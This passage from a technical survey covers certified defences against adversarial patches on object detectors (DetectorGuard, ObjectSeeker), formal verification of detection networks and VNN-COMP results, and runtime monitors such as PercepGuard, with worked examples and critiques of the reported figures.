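DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that marks where objects seem to be in the image. Each feature in this second network depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring regions are 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features across and 8 down, or 64 of the 2,304 features in an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The defence also sets all negative evidence to zero, so a patch can erase the evidence for a pedestrian in the features it touches but cannot cancel the evidence in the others.

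DetectorGuard then compares the two outputs. If a box from the ordinary detector covers the marked area, DetectorGuard returns the detector's list unchanged. If no box covers a large marked cluster, it raises an alarm and returns no boxes. If the detector reports a box where the second network found nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, because the second network misses many objects even without an attack.

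Xiang and Mittal certify a pedestrian by going through every allowed position for a patch of a given size. At each position, they set the evidence in the affected features to zero and check whether a large enough cluster remains. If it does at every position, the defence either draws a box covering at least part of the pedestrian or raises an alarm for any patch of that size at those positions. The guarantee doesn't cover the label, and a box around the whole image would satisfy it.

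### Masking half the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the alarm with a guaranteed detection. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out one side and then the other. The detector therefore runs on 120 masked images and once on the full image. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely, whatever the patch's shape.

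In an image 620 pixels wide, the vertical lines are 20 pixels apart. If a pedestrian spans pixels 300 to 400 and the patch spans 305 to 355, blacking out everything to the left of pixel 360 removes the patch and leaves a 40-pixel-wide strip of the pedestrian. A detector that recognizes the pedestrian from this strip will do so whatever the attacker prints on the patch, because none of the patch remains.

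The masked images produce many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker deletes a masked box if a box from the full image has the same label and covers more than 60% of it. It then merges similar boxes among those that remain. An attacker can control the boxes from the full image, so the proof has to show that this deletion is harmless. If the strip is 200 pixels high and the masked box fits it exactly, the box has an area of 8,000 square pixels. Any box that causes its deletion must cover more than 4,800 of them, which is 24% of the pedestrian's true box. In general, if b is the masked box, g the true box and |·| an area, the surviving box covers more than

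(0.6 · |b| − |part of b outside g|) / |g|

of the object. The object is certified if, for every allowed patch position, some mask removes the patch and yields a box for which this number is above a threshold T. Xiang and colleagues normally set T to 0. The exact guarantee is then that no single patch in the tested set can stop ObjectSeeker from returning a box that has the correct label and overlaps the object at least slightly.

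The theorem makes no assumption about the detector, so it holds even for a detector with a backdoor. If the trigger is a small square that makes the detector miss the object it is on, a certified object is still detected, because one of the masks covers the trigger.

### How many objects the patch guarantees cover

Xiang and colleagues compared the defences on the detector YOLOR, using a square patch that covers 1% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds so that recall without an attack was 80%, except on COCO, where it was 60%. The table shows certified recall in per cent.

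| Images | Defence | Patch far from the object | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| KITTI (driving) | DetectorGuard | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI (driving) | ObjectSeeker | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

The last column matters most, because people who want to hide usually wear the patch. It also gives the certified recall against an attacker who can put the patch anywhere. The figures are low partly because some objects, including 47% of those in COCO, are smaller than the patch, and no defence can recover an object that the patch covers completely.

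The 82.3% on KITTI exceeds the 80% recall without an attack because the certificate accepts any overlap, while ordinary recall requires an IoU of at least 0.5. Any overlap is enough for counting people but may not be enough for steering around them. When Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall on VOC over increasingly strict values of T, it fell from 58.9% to 34.5% for distant patches and from 18.0% to about 4% for patches on the object. They also built a version that certifies an IoU of at least 0.5, but it covers only distant patches, and its certified recall is 48% on VOC and 38% on COCO.

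ObjectSeeker runs without being given the patch's size, but each certificate applies only to the sizes and shapes tested. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall for patches away from the object, but steadily lowered it for patches on the object. The guarantee therefore largely excludes adversarial clothing, which covers most of the wearer. It allows any pixel values within the patch, including colours that no printer can reproduce, so in this respect it is stricter than it needs to be.

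Both defences lower AP on clean images by only about one point, but they differ in the computation they need. DetectorGuard is barely slower than an ordinary detector if its two networks run on separate graphics cards. ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames per second on VOC with eight graphics cards, smaller images and 10 lines in each direction instead of 30.

Certification also requires the ground-truth bounding boxes, so it takes place in the laboratory. When ObjectSeeker runs in a car, its output does not show which of the pedestrians ahead belong to the certified share. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certifying images that already contain a patch when they reach a deployed model.

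Other recent successors mainly concern classifiers rather than object detectors. *CertMask* (2025) builds a set of masks that provably covers a patch of known size in any position, and leaves unknown sizes to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies that the system will detect every harmful patched version of an image. Its method also works for some images that earlier methods could not certify because the model misclassified them or gave their masked copies inconsistent labels.

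Progress on object detectors has been slower. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues described certified defences for them as "still at an early stage". They attributed the difficulty to IoU matching, NMS and the prediction of box coordinates. Their own LipSSD has no certificate for the final boxes.

### Why an uncertified defence can score higher

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, a guarantee does not seem to be worth the lower accuracy under attack. They attacked YOLOv3 with one patch made by the T-SEA method. AP for people was 32 without a defence, 69 with ObjectSeeker, which has a proof, and 87 with NutNet, which removes patches but has no proof. On Faster R-CNN, AP was 71 with ObjectSeeker and 86 with NutNet.

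These numbers come from a non-adaptive test, so they make NutNet the better choice only against attackers who use ready-made patterns. Zheng and colleagues also found NutNet fairly vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which may lower its 87. Such attacks may also lower ObjectSeeker's 69, since it is an empirical result too. Only ObjectSeeker's certified recall is guaranteed against every attack in the threat model.

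Part of the gap may also come from AP's IoU threshold, because a box around only a person's legs satisfies ObjectSeeker's guarantee but usually counts as an error under AP.

The reply is a stronger argument for certificates in general than for ObjectSeeker. For patches on the object, ObjectSeeker's guaranteed minimum is 18% of objects on VOC and 10% on KITTI. A security engineer who has to assume a skilled attacker can rely on that minimum, but it leaves most pedestrians without a guarantee. The two approaches can also be combined, because ObjectSeeker accepts any detector. An engineer could put an adversarially trained detector inside it and certify the combination, which would take 121 detector runs per image.

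### An attacker with two patches

The standard certificates assume a single patch. If two stickers are in opposite corners of the image with a pedestrian between them, ObjectSeeker may still detect the pedestrian but can no longer guarantee it. Any of its masks that covers both stickers also covers nearly all of the image, including the pedestrian.

Xiang and colleagues solve this by applying two masks at once, in every combination. Even a reduced set of 40 masks gives 820 combinations, and the default 120 would give 7,260. They tested the reduced set on 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for distant patches, 24.6% for nearby ones and 5.1% for patches on the object.

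However, they checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, because an image has more than 100 billion. A certificate has to cover every position, so these figures are upper limits on certified recall. DetectorGuard's test with two 32-pixel patches also gives only an upper limit, because Xiang and Mittal checked a sixteenth of the combinations. Certified recall for patches on the object fell from 8.7% to 3.1% in that test, which used 50 images and assumed an ordinary detector that makes no mistakes on clean images.

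Xiang and Mittal argue that several patches do much more damage than one only if they are close to the object, and therefore to each other, so they can be treated as one larger patch. This is plausible for most attacks, and in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark a second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's AP only from 69.2 to 68.9. But the argument and the benchmark result are both empirical, so anyone who relies on them is no longer relying on the proof.

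### Phantoms and deliberate alarms

Neither patch guarantee covers fabrication. ObjectSeeker may make fabrication easier, because the attacker has 121 chances to create a phantom. A false box in a single masked image reaches the output unless a box from the full image already covers most of it. DetectorGuard passes on any phantom that the ordinary detector reports. Xiang and Mittal suggest rechecking the contents of each box with a robust image classifier, but only as an empirical defence.

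An attacker can also try to trigger DetectorGuard's alarm on purpose. The guarantee requires only a detection or an alarm, so a system that raises an alarm in every frame satisfies it. The design appears vulnerable to this attack because it sets negative evidence to zero but puts no upper limit on positive evidence. A patch could therefore make the second network report strong evidence of an object where the ordinary detector finds none. Xiang and Mittal did not test such an attack.

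Even without an attacker, DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.7% of clean KITTI images. At 20 frames per second, the KITTI rate would mean one false alarm about every three seconds on average. Xiang and Mittal propose that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alarm, but this is hardly practical at that rate. The car could instead react only to several alarms in a row, but an attacker could then hide a pedestrian during the frames whose alarms it ignores. If the car brakes at every alarm, a sticker by the road may be enough to stop traffic. Surveillance operators can tolerate false alarms more easily, because a guard who checks the screen may well spot both the patch and the person wearing it.

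## Formal verification of a detector

Formal verification aims to prove that a detector's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. It analyzes the network with its actual weights, rather than a procedure built around the network, like ObjectSeeker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, contrasts such a proof with a test-set score, which covers only the inputs tested.

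A verifier receives a query with three parts: an input set, a network and an output property. For example, the input set might contain every image in which no colour value differs by more than two levels from one street photograph. The property might be that the detector's box overlaps the pedestrian with an IoU above 0.5. Each of the 921,600 colour values in a 640 by 480 photograph can take up to five values within this limit, so the set contains up to 5 to the power of 921,600 images. That is too many to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them together.

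"Safe" means the property holds for every image in the set. "Unsafe" means it fails for at least one image, which the verifier supplies as a counterexample. "Unknown" means the verifier could not decide, because its calculations were too coarse or it ran out of time. This result is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

A verifier is sound if its "safe" and "unsafe" answers are always right. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is therefore sound, although it is useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "unsafe".

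An attack such as projected gradient descent can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. Complete verifiers combine attacks with bounds on the network's output, which can prove a query safe but cannot produce a counterexample. The widely used tool α,β-CROWN first attacks the network, then computes quick bounds, and finally splits any unresolved query into smaller ones.

### Missed, mislabelled and invented objects

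*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines properties for three kinds of detector error. Suppose an image contains m objects with true boxes G₁ to Gₘ, the detector returns n boxes D₁ to Dₙ, and τ is the IoU threshold.

| Error to rule out | Property that must hold for every image in the input set |
|---|---|
| Missed object | n ≥ m, and every G has some D with IoU(G, D) > τ |
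| Mislabelled object | n ≥ m, and every G has some D with IoU(G, D) > τ and the same class |
| Invented object | n ≤ m, and every D has some G with IoU(D, G) > τ and the same class |

A detector that satisfies the property for mislabelled objects also satisfies the one for missed objects, because a missed object has no box with the right label.

These definitions are slightly weaker than ordinary evaluation, which matches each prediction to at most one object. Suppose two pedestrians have same-sized boxes 100 pixels wide, one shifted 40 pixels to the right of the other. A predicted box of the same size halfway between them has an IoU of 80/120 = 0.67 with both. If the detector returns this box and a second one where there is no object, the property for missed objects holds at τ = 0.5, even though the detector has returned only one box for two people. The property for invented objects would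 fail because of the second box, so an engineer should verify both properties.

Elboher and colleagues tested only the simplest case, in which each image contains one object and the network always returns one box. A missed object and a phantom object are then the same error, a box in the wrong place. Because the network cannot return zero boxes, the experiments do not cover phantom objects on empty roads.

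### Calculating bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to reason about a whole input set. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and calculates the intervals layer by layer. Take a toy network whose only input is a pixel p between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which replace negative values with zero:

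a = max(0, 2p − 0.6) and b = max(0, 2p − 1)

The output is a − b. The interval for a is 0.2 to 0.6 and for b is 0 to 0.2, so the calculated output interval is 0 to 0.6. The output actually stays between 0.2 and 0.4. The calculated lower limit is too low because it combines the value of a at p = 0.4 with the value of b at p = 0.6, and the pixel cannot have both values at once. If the property requires an output above 0.1, the network is safe, but interval bound propagation returns "unknown".

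A method called CROWN tracks how the neurons depend on the input by using straight lines as limits. Over this range, a equals 2p − 0.6 and b never exceeds p − 0.4. The output is therefore at least (2p − 0.6) − (p − 0.4) = p − 0.2, which is never below 0.2, so the verifier can return "safe". In real networks, errors accumulate over many layers and make even these tighter limits loose.

### Why IoU is hard to bound

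The property to be verified for a detector usually involves IoU, which the network doesn't calculate. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA addressed this problem in *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), for aircraft that locate a runway by camera. Their method, IBP IoU, uses an existing verifier to calculate an interval for each edge of the predicted box, then calculates the lowest IoU possible within those intervals. It certifies the image if this IoU is at least 0.5.

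Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box has the same left edge and height but a width anywhere between 90 and 110 pixels. The lowest possible IoU is 0.9, at a width of 90. At a width of 110, the IoU is 100/110, or about 0.91.

Interval arithmetic applied to one operation at a time gives a much lower figure. The overlap is between 18,000 and 20,000 square pixels, and the predicted area is between 18,000 and 22,000. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the overlap, so its largest calculated value is 20,000 + 22,000 − 18,000 = 24,000. The lower limit on IoU is therefore 18,000/24,000 = 0.75. This calculation uses two different widths for the same box, 90 pixels for the overlap and 110 pixels for the predicted area.

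This gap would not matter at a threshold of 0.5, but it grows with the uncertainty. For widths between 70 and 130 pixels, the lowest true IoU is 0.7, while the operation-by-operation limit is 14,000/32,000 ≈ 0.44. The verifier would then fail to certify a box whose IoU is always above 0.5.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using how IoU changes as a single edge moves. If the other three edges stay fixed, IoU rises as the edge moves towards its true position and falls as it moves away. The lowest IoU must therefore occur when every edge is at one end of its interval, so checking these combinations gives the exact minimum. This takes negligible time compared with finding the intervals. The minimum is exact only for the given intervals, which may be wider than the network's real output range.

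They trained small networks on 90 by 90 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 256 by 256 pixel synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. The table gives the percentage of runway images certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, using CROWN for the edges. Sizes are in levels on the 0-to-255 scale, assuming the networks received values from 0 to 1, as is usual.

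| Change to the image | Largest change (levels) | IoU bounded one operation at a time | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise on every value | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Separate noise on every value | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Separate noise on every value | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

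The exact IoU bound helps, but the intervals for the box edges matter just as much. When those intervals came from simple interval propagation through the network, the method certified no boxes, regardless of the IoU calculation.

The certified noise is at most 0.2 levels per pixel, too small to produce a different image that a camera storing whole-number levels could record. The proof therefore covers only the recorded image and fractional changes that might arise when software resizes it. Brightness shifts are easier to certify because one number sets the change to every pixel, so the changes can combine in fewer harmful ways.

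Cohen and colleagues also followed one landing approach and found that the guarantee was weakest far from the runway. In one distant image, a brightness shift of half a level lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34. They call the network unstable there, which is plausible because a small box leaves little room for error. However, their method cannot return "unsafe", so loose bounds could also explain the low figure.

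### Removing the division

Many verifiers do not support division, which IoU requires. Elboher and colleagues avoid it by rewriting the condition. If A_I is the area of the overlap and A_U the area of the union, then

IoU > τ is equivalent to A_I − τ · A_U > 0

They add layers to the end of the network that calculate the left-hand side, and the verifier checks whether it stays positive. With the same 100 by 200 pixel box and τ = 0.5, a prediction shifted sideways by 20 pixels gives 16,000 − 0.5 × 24,000 = 4,000 and passes. A shift of 40 pixels gives 12,000 − 0.5 × 28,000 = −2,000 and fails.

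The new condition, which Elboher and colleagues call linear, is linear in the two areas, but each area is a width times a height, so the verifier still has to handle products. Rewriting the condition also does not tighten the bounds. For widths between 70 and 130 pixels, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 14,000 − 0.5 × 32,000 = −2,000, which still does not settle the query.

This lets a complete verifier work on the whole problem by branch and bound, which divides a query that is too hard into easier ones. Suppose it considers widths from 70 to 100 and from 100 to 130 separately. In the narrower range, the largest calculated union is 26,000, so the lower limit is 14,000 − 13,000 = 1,000. In the wider range, the overlap is always 20,000 and the union is at most 26,000, so the lower limit is 7,000. Both lower limits are positive, so the original query is safe.

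Verifiers usually split on neurons instead of box widths. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for ReLU networks. The verifier picks a neuron and considers separately the inputs for which the neuron outputs zero and those for which it passes its value on. The neuron is linear in each case, which tightens the bounds. But the number of cases can double with every split, so 20 splits can produce about a million. Ren and colleagues split on several neurons at once and skip intermediate steps, which cut average verification time by 17 to 30% on classifiers of handwritten digits and of photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels.

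To check for mislabelling, Elboher and colleagues run two queries, one on the position of the box and one on its class. They give each query a short time limit and double it until either query finds a counterexample, which shows that the detector is unsafe, or both prove it safe. In theory this always ends, but their experiments had a five-minute limit, after which the answer was "unknown".

### Proofs and counterexamples compared

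Elboher and colleagues compared their method with versions of IBP IoU on digit images, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. CROWN-IBP in the table is a faster, less precise variant of CROWN.

| Method | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation, exact IoU bound | 182 | 0 | 498 | 0.01 s |
| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU bound | 240 | 0 | 440 | 0.01 s |
| Complete method | 183 | 240 | 257 | 2.73 s |

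The paper emphasizes that its complete method settled 423 of 680 queries, compared with 240 for the best alternative, IBP IoU. But 240 of the 423 answers are counterexamples, which IBP IoU cannot produce. The complete method proved only 183 queries safe, while IBP IoU proved 240. A complete method can prove fewer queries than an incomplete one when it runs out of time. A sound tool cannot prove a query safe if it has a counterexample, so if both tools are sound, IBP IoU must have proved at least 57 of the 257 queries that the complete method left unknown. Running both methods would therefore have settled at least 480 queries.

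On runway images, the complete method solved 434 queries according to the text but 394 according to the table (135 safe and 259 unsafe). The method's row in the table also totals 40 fewer queries than the other rows, so missing results may explain the difference. Even if all 40 were safe, the method would have proved 175 queries safe, compared with 263 for IBP IoU with CROWN-IBP.

The comparison leaves out the strongest version of IBP IoU, which uses plain CROWN. Elboher and colleagues write that this version did not support the noise levels they used. The omission could matter a great deal, because in Cohen and colleagues' own runway tests with noise of 0.1 levels, plain CROWN certified 97.2% of images and CROWN-IBP only 8.3%.

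An "unsafe" answer also doesn't always mean that an attack caused the error. The runway network's average IoU was only 0.52 on ordinary images, so it probably failed the 0.5 threshold on many of them without any noise. Elboher and colleagues do not report removing such images. Their traffic-sign test, where the average IoU was 0.73, shows a similar effect. With noise of at most 0.03 levels, the verifier proved all 100 images safe at τ = 0.5 but only 55 at τ = 0.7. Noise that small hardly moves a box, so most of the other 45 boxes were probably too inaccurate even without it.

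### From one object to a street scene

These networks have five or six layers and handle one object per image, without NMS. Both teams leave NMS and street scenes with many objects to later work. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described formal verification as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

The closest thing to a standard test for detectors is a YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the benchmark's network as a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, which its developers trained on attacked images. The network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, less than a hundredth as many pixels as a 640 by 480 photograph. Each of its 169 grid cells predicts five boxes, for a total of 845.

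The query counts as safe if at least one of the 845 boxes still detects the original object with enough confidence. This property allows any number of phantoms. It also covers only the raw boxes, before NMS, which could delete the only good one. Suppose the good box is the same size as a pedestrian 100 pixels wide but 30 pixels too far to the right, so its IoU with the pedestrian is 0.54. An attacker creates a higher-scoring box of the same size and class another 30 pixels to the right. The IoU between the two boxes is also 0.54, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes the good one. The remaining box has an IoU of only 0.25 with the pedestrian, even though the verifier correctly returned "safe".

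Detectors without NMS, such as DETR and the default version of YOLO26, avoid this problem. However, DETR is a transformer, and the competition's image-classification benchmark for vision transformers uses networks with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark includes vision transformers in larger networks, but those networks take only five numbers as input.

In 2025, the YOLO benchmark was in the competition's extended track. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., November 2026) reports on the next round, in which the 72 YOLO queries counted towards the regular track. The time limit for these queries averaged five minutes. The table gives the leading tools' results on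 all 3,373 queries in the 24 regular benchmarks.

| Tool | Points (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, but this is weak evidence about detectors because most of the networks are classifiers or controllers. Points are also relative, since the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 however many queries it leaves open. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed the YOLO benchmark.

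Results on image classifiers show how quickly computing time grows. For another benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six small classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 queries, including 14% of those for one network. The developers had trained these networks to make proofs easier, which reduces accuracy. One network, with proofs for changes of up to 8 levels, classified only 57% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%.

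A chain of networks can have a much weaker guarantee than the detector alone. In one design for automatic landing, a detector finds the runway, and a second network finds its four corners in the cropped image. Cohen and colleagues combined their results for a runway detector with another team's proofs about a corner-finding network. The detector's guarantee held on every test image with noise of 0.0002 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the corner-finding network's limit was 0.00000001. At most, the pair is guaranteed up to the smaller noise level, and even that is optimistic because noise can shift the detector's box and so change which part of the image the second network receives.

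### How far to trust the verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A "safe" answer is harder to check because it depends on the verifier's bounds being right, and verifiers can contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool, Agate, whose developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug. They list none for Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool.

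These counts may miss wrong proofs, because organizers usually discover one only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore deliberately include counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, or problems whose answers the organizers know in advance. A longer-term aim is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 organizers therefore required a counterexample's input to satisfy the query exactly. They tolerated small differences in the output, but did not let a counterexample that relied on this tolerance overrule another tool's proof.

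Like a signature, a proof also stops applying if engineers compress the detector afterwards, because compression changes the weights.

### Camera movement, blur and hidden objects

A limit on each pixel's change is convenient for verifiers, but it describes few of the changes a camera encounters. Rain, movement and printed patches alter some pixels by far more than the certified amounts. Verifiers can also handle changes controlled by a single number, as Cohen and colleagues showed for brightness and contrast. They did not test blur, but it could be handled the same way, for example by mixing an image with 0 to 20% of a blurred copy.

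Camera movement is harder to verify because each pixel depends on the camera's position in a complicated way. The VNN-COMP benchmark MetaRoom covers this problem for classifiers of indoor objects. It gives the range of each pixel as a simulated camera moves, and the verifier must prove that the label stays the same for all images within those ranges. These images include every real view, but also many impossible ones, because the pixels can vary independently. To keep the queries manageable, the benchmark uses tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards. A car at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres between frames at 20 frames per second, roughly 70,000 times as far.

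*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks when obstructions hide part of the scene. These networks locate particular points on an object rather than draw boxes. The share of images it could verify stayed fairly stable as more obstructions appeared in the background but dropped quickly when they overlapped the object, so many of the most important cases have no guarantee.

### Whether a proof says anything about the next image

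A proof about one photograph and slightly altered versions of it does not directly cover the next photograph. Two successive frames from a moving car usually differ by more than the certified noise, since edges move across pixels and change the pixel values by many levels. The car also cannot run the same verification on each new frame, because it would need the true bounding box, as ObjectSeeker's certificates do. A verifier could check whether the detector's own output is stable, but a detector that consistently misses a pedestrian would pass.

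Proofs on many images can still support a statistical claim. If engineers choose test images at random from the conditions in which the detector will work, the share they can certify estimates the share they could certify among new images. The sample has to be large, because even if all of 40 random images pass, the true rate could be as low as 93% at the 95% confidence level. Cohen and colleagues' 40 runway images all came from one airport in clear weather, so they don't support a statistical claim about rain or other airports. An attacker can also wait for an image that has no guarantee.

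Statistical methods can estimate how reliably a detector will work on a new image without any formal proof. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies one to an unmodified small YOLO detector on COCO. The method uses labelled images to decide how many of the detector's boxes to keep, so that in about 90% of cases a box with the right label covers at least 60% of the object. It works with a full-size detector and ordinary photographs, but it assumes that new images resemble the labelled ones, and an attacker can make that assumption false.

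The most direct way to extend a proof beyond known photographs is to describe the possible scenes with a few numbers. Two VNN-COMP benchmarks do this by placing an image-generating network in front of the network being verified. In one, four numbers set an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and the appearance of the surroundings. The verifier can then prove a property for every position within a range, including positions nobody photographed. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so engineers still need evidence that those images resemble what a real camera records.

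## Checks while the system is running

Test scores, certificates and proofs describe how a detector behaves over a set of images, but they don't show whether the list of boxes a car has just received is right. Finding 95% of the pedestrians in a test set is a reason to trust a detector in general, but the figure doesn't identify the next pedestrian it will miss. A mediocre detector can still be quite reliable about a large, well-lit pedestrian directly ahead.

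*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes runtime monitoring as checking the current input, rather than every possible input, and raising an alarm when safety might be violated. A monitor doesn't have the correct bounding boxes, so it has to infer errors from other signs, such as an implausible movement or an unusual image. It therefore misses some errors and raises some false alarms, and attackers can study it just as they study the detector.

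### What the confidence score leaves out

The easiest sign to check is the detector's own confidence score. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. If only 600 of 1,000 such boxes are correct, the detector is overconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors based on neural networks are miscalibrated even on familiar data. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), scores on unfamiliar data can be too high or too low, and the error can vary by class and object size.

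Engineers can recalibrate a detector by fitting a correction to its scores on labelled images, but this doesn't improve the bounding boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the confidence scores more reliable, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. A score threshold that finds 90% of pedestrians on a clear day may also find far fewer in fog, so the monitor in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) estimates the recall, precision and false-alarm rate that each threshold gives under current conditions.

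A detector gives no score to a pedestrian it misses. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors also give no probability that a region is empty, which a planner needs before it steers a car there.

Good calibration doesn't help against an attacker either. A detector may be right about nine in ten of the boxes it scores at 0.9 on ordinary roads and still give a score of 0.99 to a phantom object created by an attacker.

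### Checking movement against the label

A person usually moves more slowly than a car and has a taller, narrower box. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, introduces PercepGuard, a monitor that uses such regularities to detect mislabelling attacks. For each tracked object, PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of the box in every frame to a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the track with each new box. The network predicts the object's class without access to the pixels, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. A pattern that makes the detector label a car as a person will therefore set off the alarm if the box still moves like a car.

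Accuracy levelled off after about five frames. Man and colleagues say this is 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their driving videos run at five frames a second, so the five frames covered about a second of movement. A faster camera may need more frames, since objects hardly move in 0.17 seconds.

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard has to fool both networks. Man and colleagues simulated this by minimizing

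‖Δ‖ + μ₁ · L_label(Δ) + μ₂ · L_track(Δ)

where Δ is the change to the video. L_label measures how far the detector is from calling the car a person, and L_track measures how far PercepGuard's network is from agreeing. For an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor, μ₂ is zero. The table shows how many of the successful mislabellings PercepGuard detected. Patch sizes are in pixels, in an image of 416 by 416.

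| Data | Attacker | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real driving videos | Unaware of PercepGuard, any patch size | 99.6–100% |
| Real driving videos | Aware, 20 × 20 patch | 98.7% |
| Real driving videos | Aware, 60 × 60 patch | 85.7% |
| Real driving videos | Aware, can alter over half the image | 42.4% |
| Simulation with speed data | Aware, 60 × 60 patch | 99.4% |
| Simulation with speed data | Aware, also falsifies the car's own speed | 85.3% |
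| Simulation with speed data | Aware, also falsifies its speed and lidar | 72.7% |

Speed data should help because an attacker can make a car's box tall and narrow like a pedestrian's, but a pedestrian can't keep pace with traffic at 40 mph. Man and colleagues attribute the rise from 86% to 99% to speed data, but the two figures come from different data, so speed may not explain the whole gain.

PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of tracked objects in the real videos and 8% in simulation. These rates are per object, so a car that tracks 400 objects in an hour of city driving would have about 20 false alarms at the 5% rate.

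Man and colleagues also mounted a screen on the back of a vehicle, or projected images onto it, and followed it with a camera. PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 attacks. In both misses, the screen showed a picture of a person while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. The main attacks PercepGuard doesn't cover are hiding attacks, because it has no track to check for a pedestrian the detector never reports.

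### Looking for a face, hands and legs

Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, proposed checking each detection against features that people would use to recognise the object. For a box labelled "person", separate networks look for a face, a palm and legs. The trustworthiness score is the total overlapping area of all features whose overlap with the box is at least 70%. The monitor accepts the detection if this score is high enough.

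The method's performance depends on the choice of features. With faces alone, the combined measure of precision and recall was worse than with the confidence score. Adding palms helped slightly, but the method outperformed the confidence score only after legs were added as well. With all three features, precision improved by about 20% on average, with a gain of about 40% at low confidence thresholds and none at high ones.

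The method is appealing because an operator can understand why it rejected a detection, for example because the box contains no face, hands or legs. Ghobrial and colleagues did not test it against attackers. A patch that makes the detector label a car as a person would have to fool the feature networks too, but a photograph of a person shown on a screen has all the features and would probably pass. PercepGuard is better suited to that attack. Distance is also a problem, because a palm is too small to detect on a person who is 12 pixels wide.

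Ghobrial and colleagues also tried to flag images with missed people by adding up the areas of all boxes below the confidence threshold. This raised precision by only about 5% on average.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

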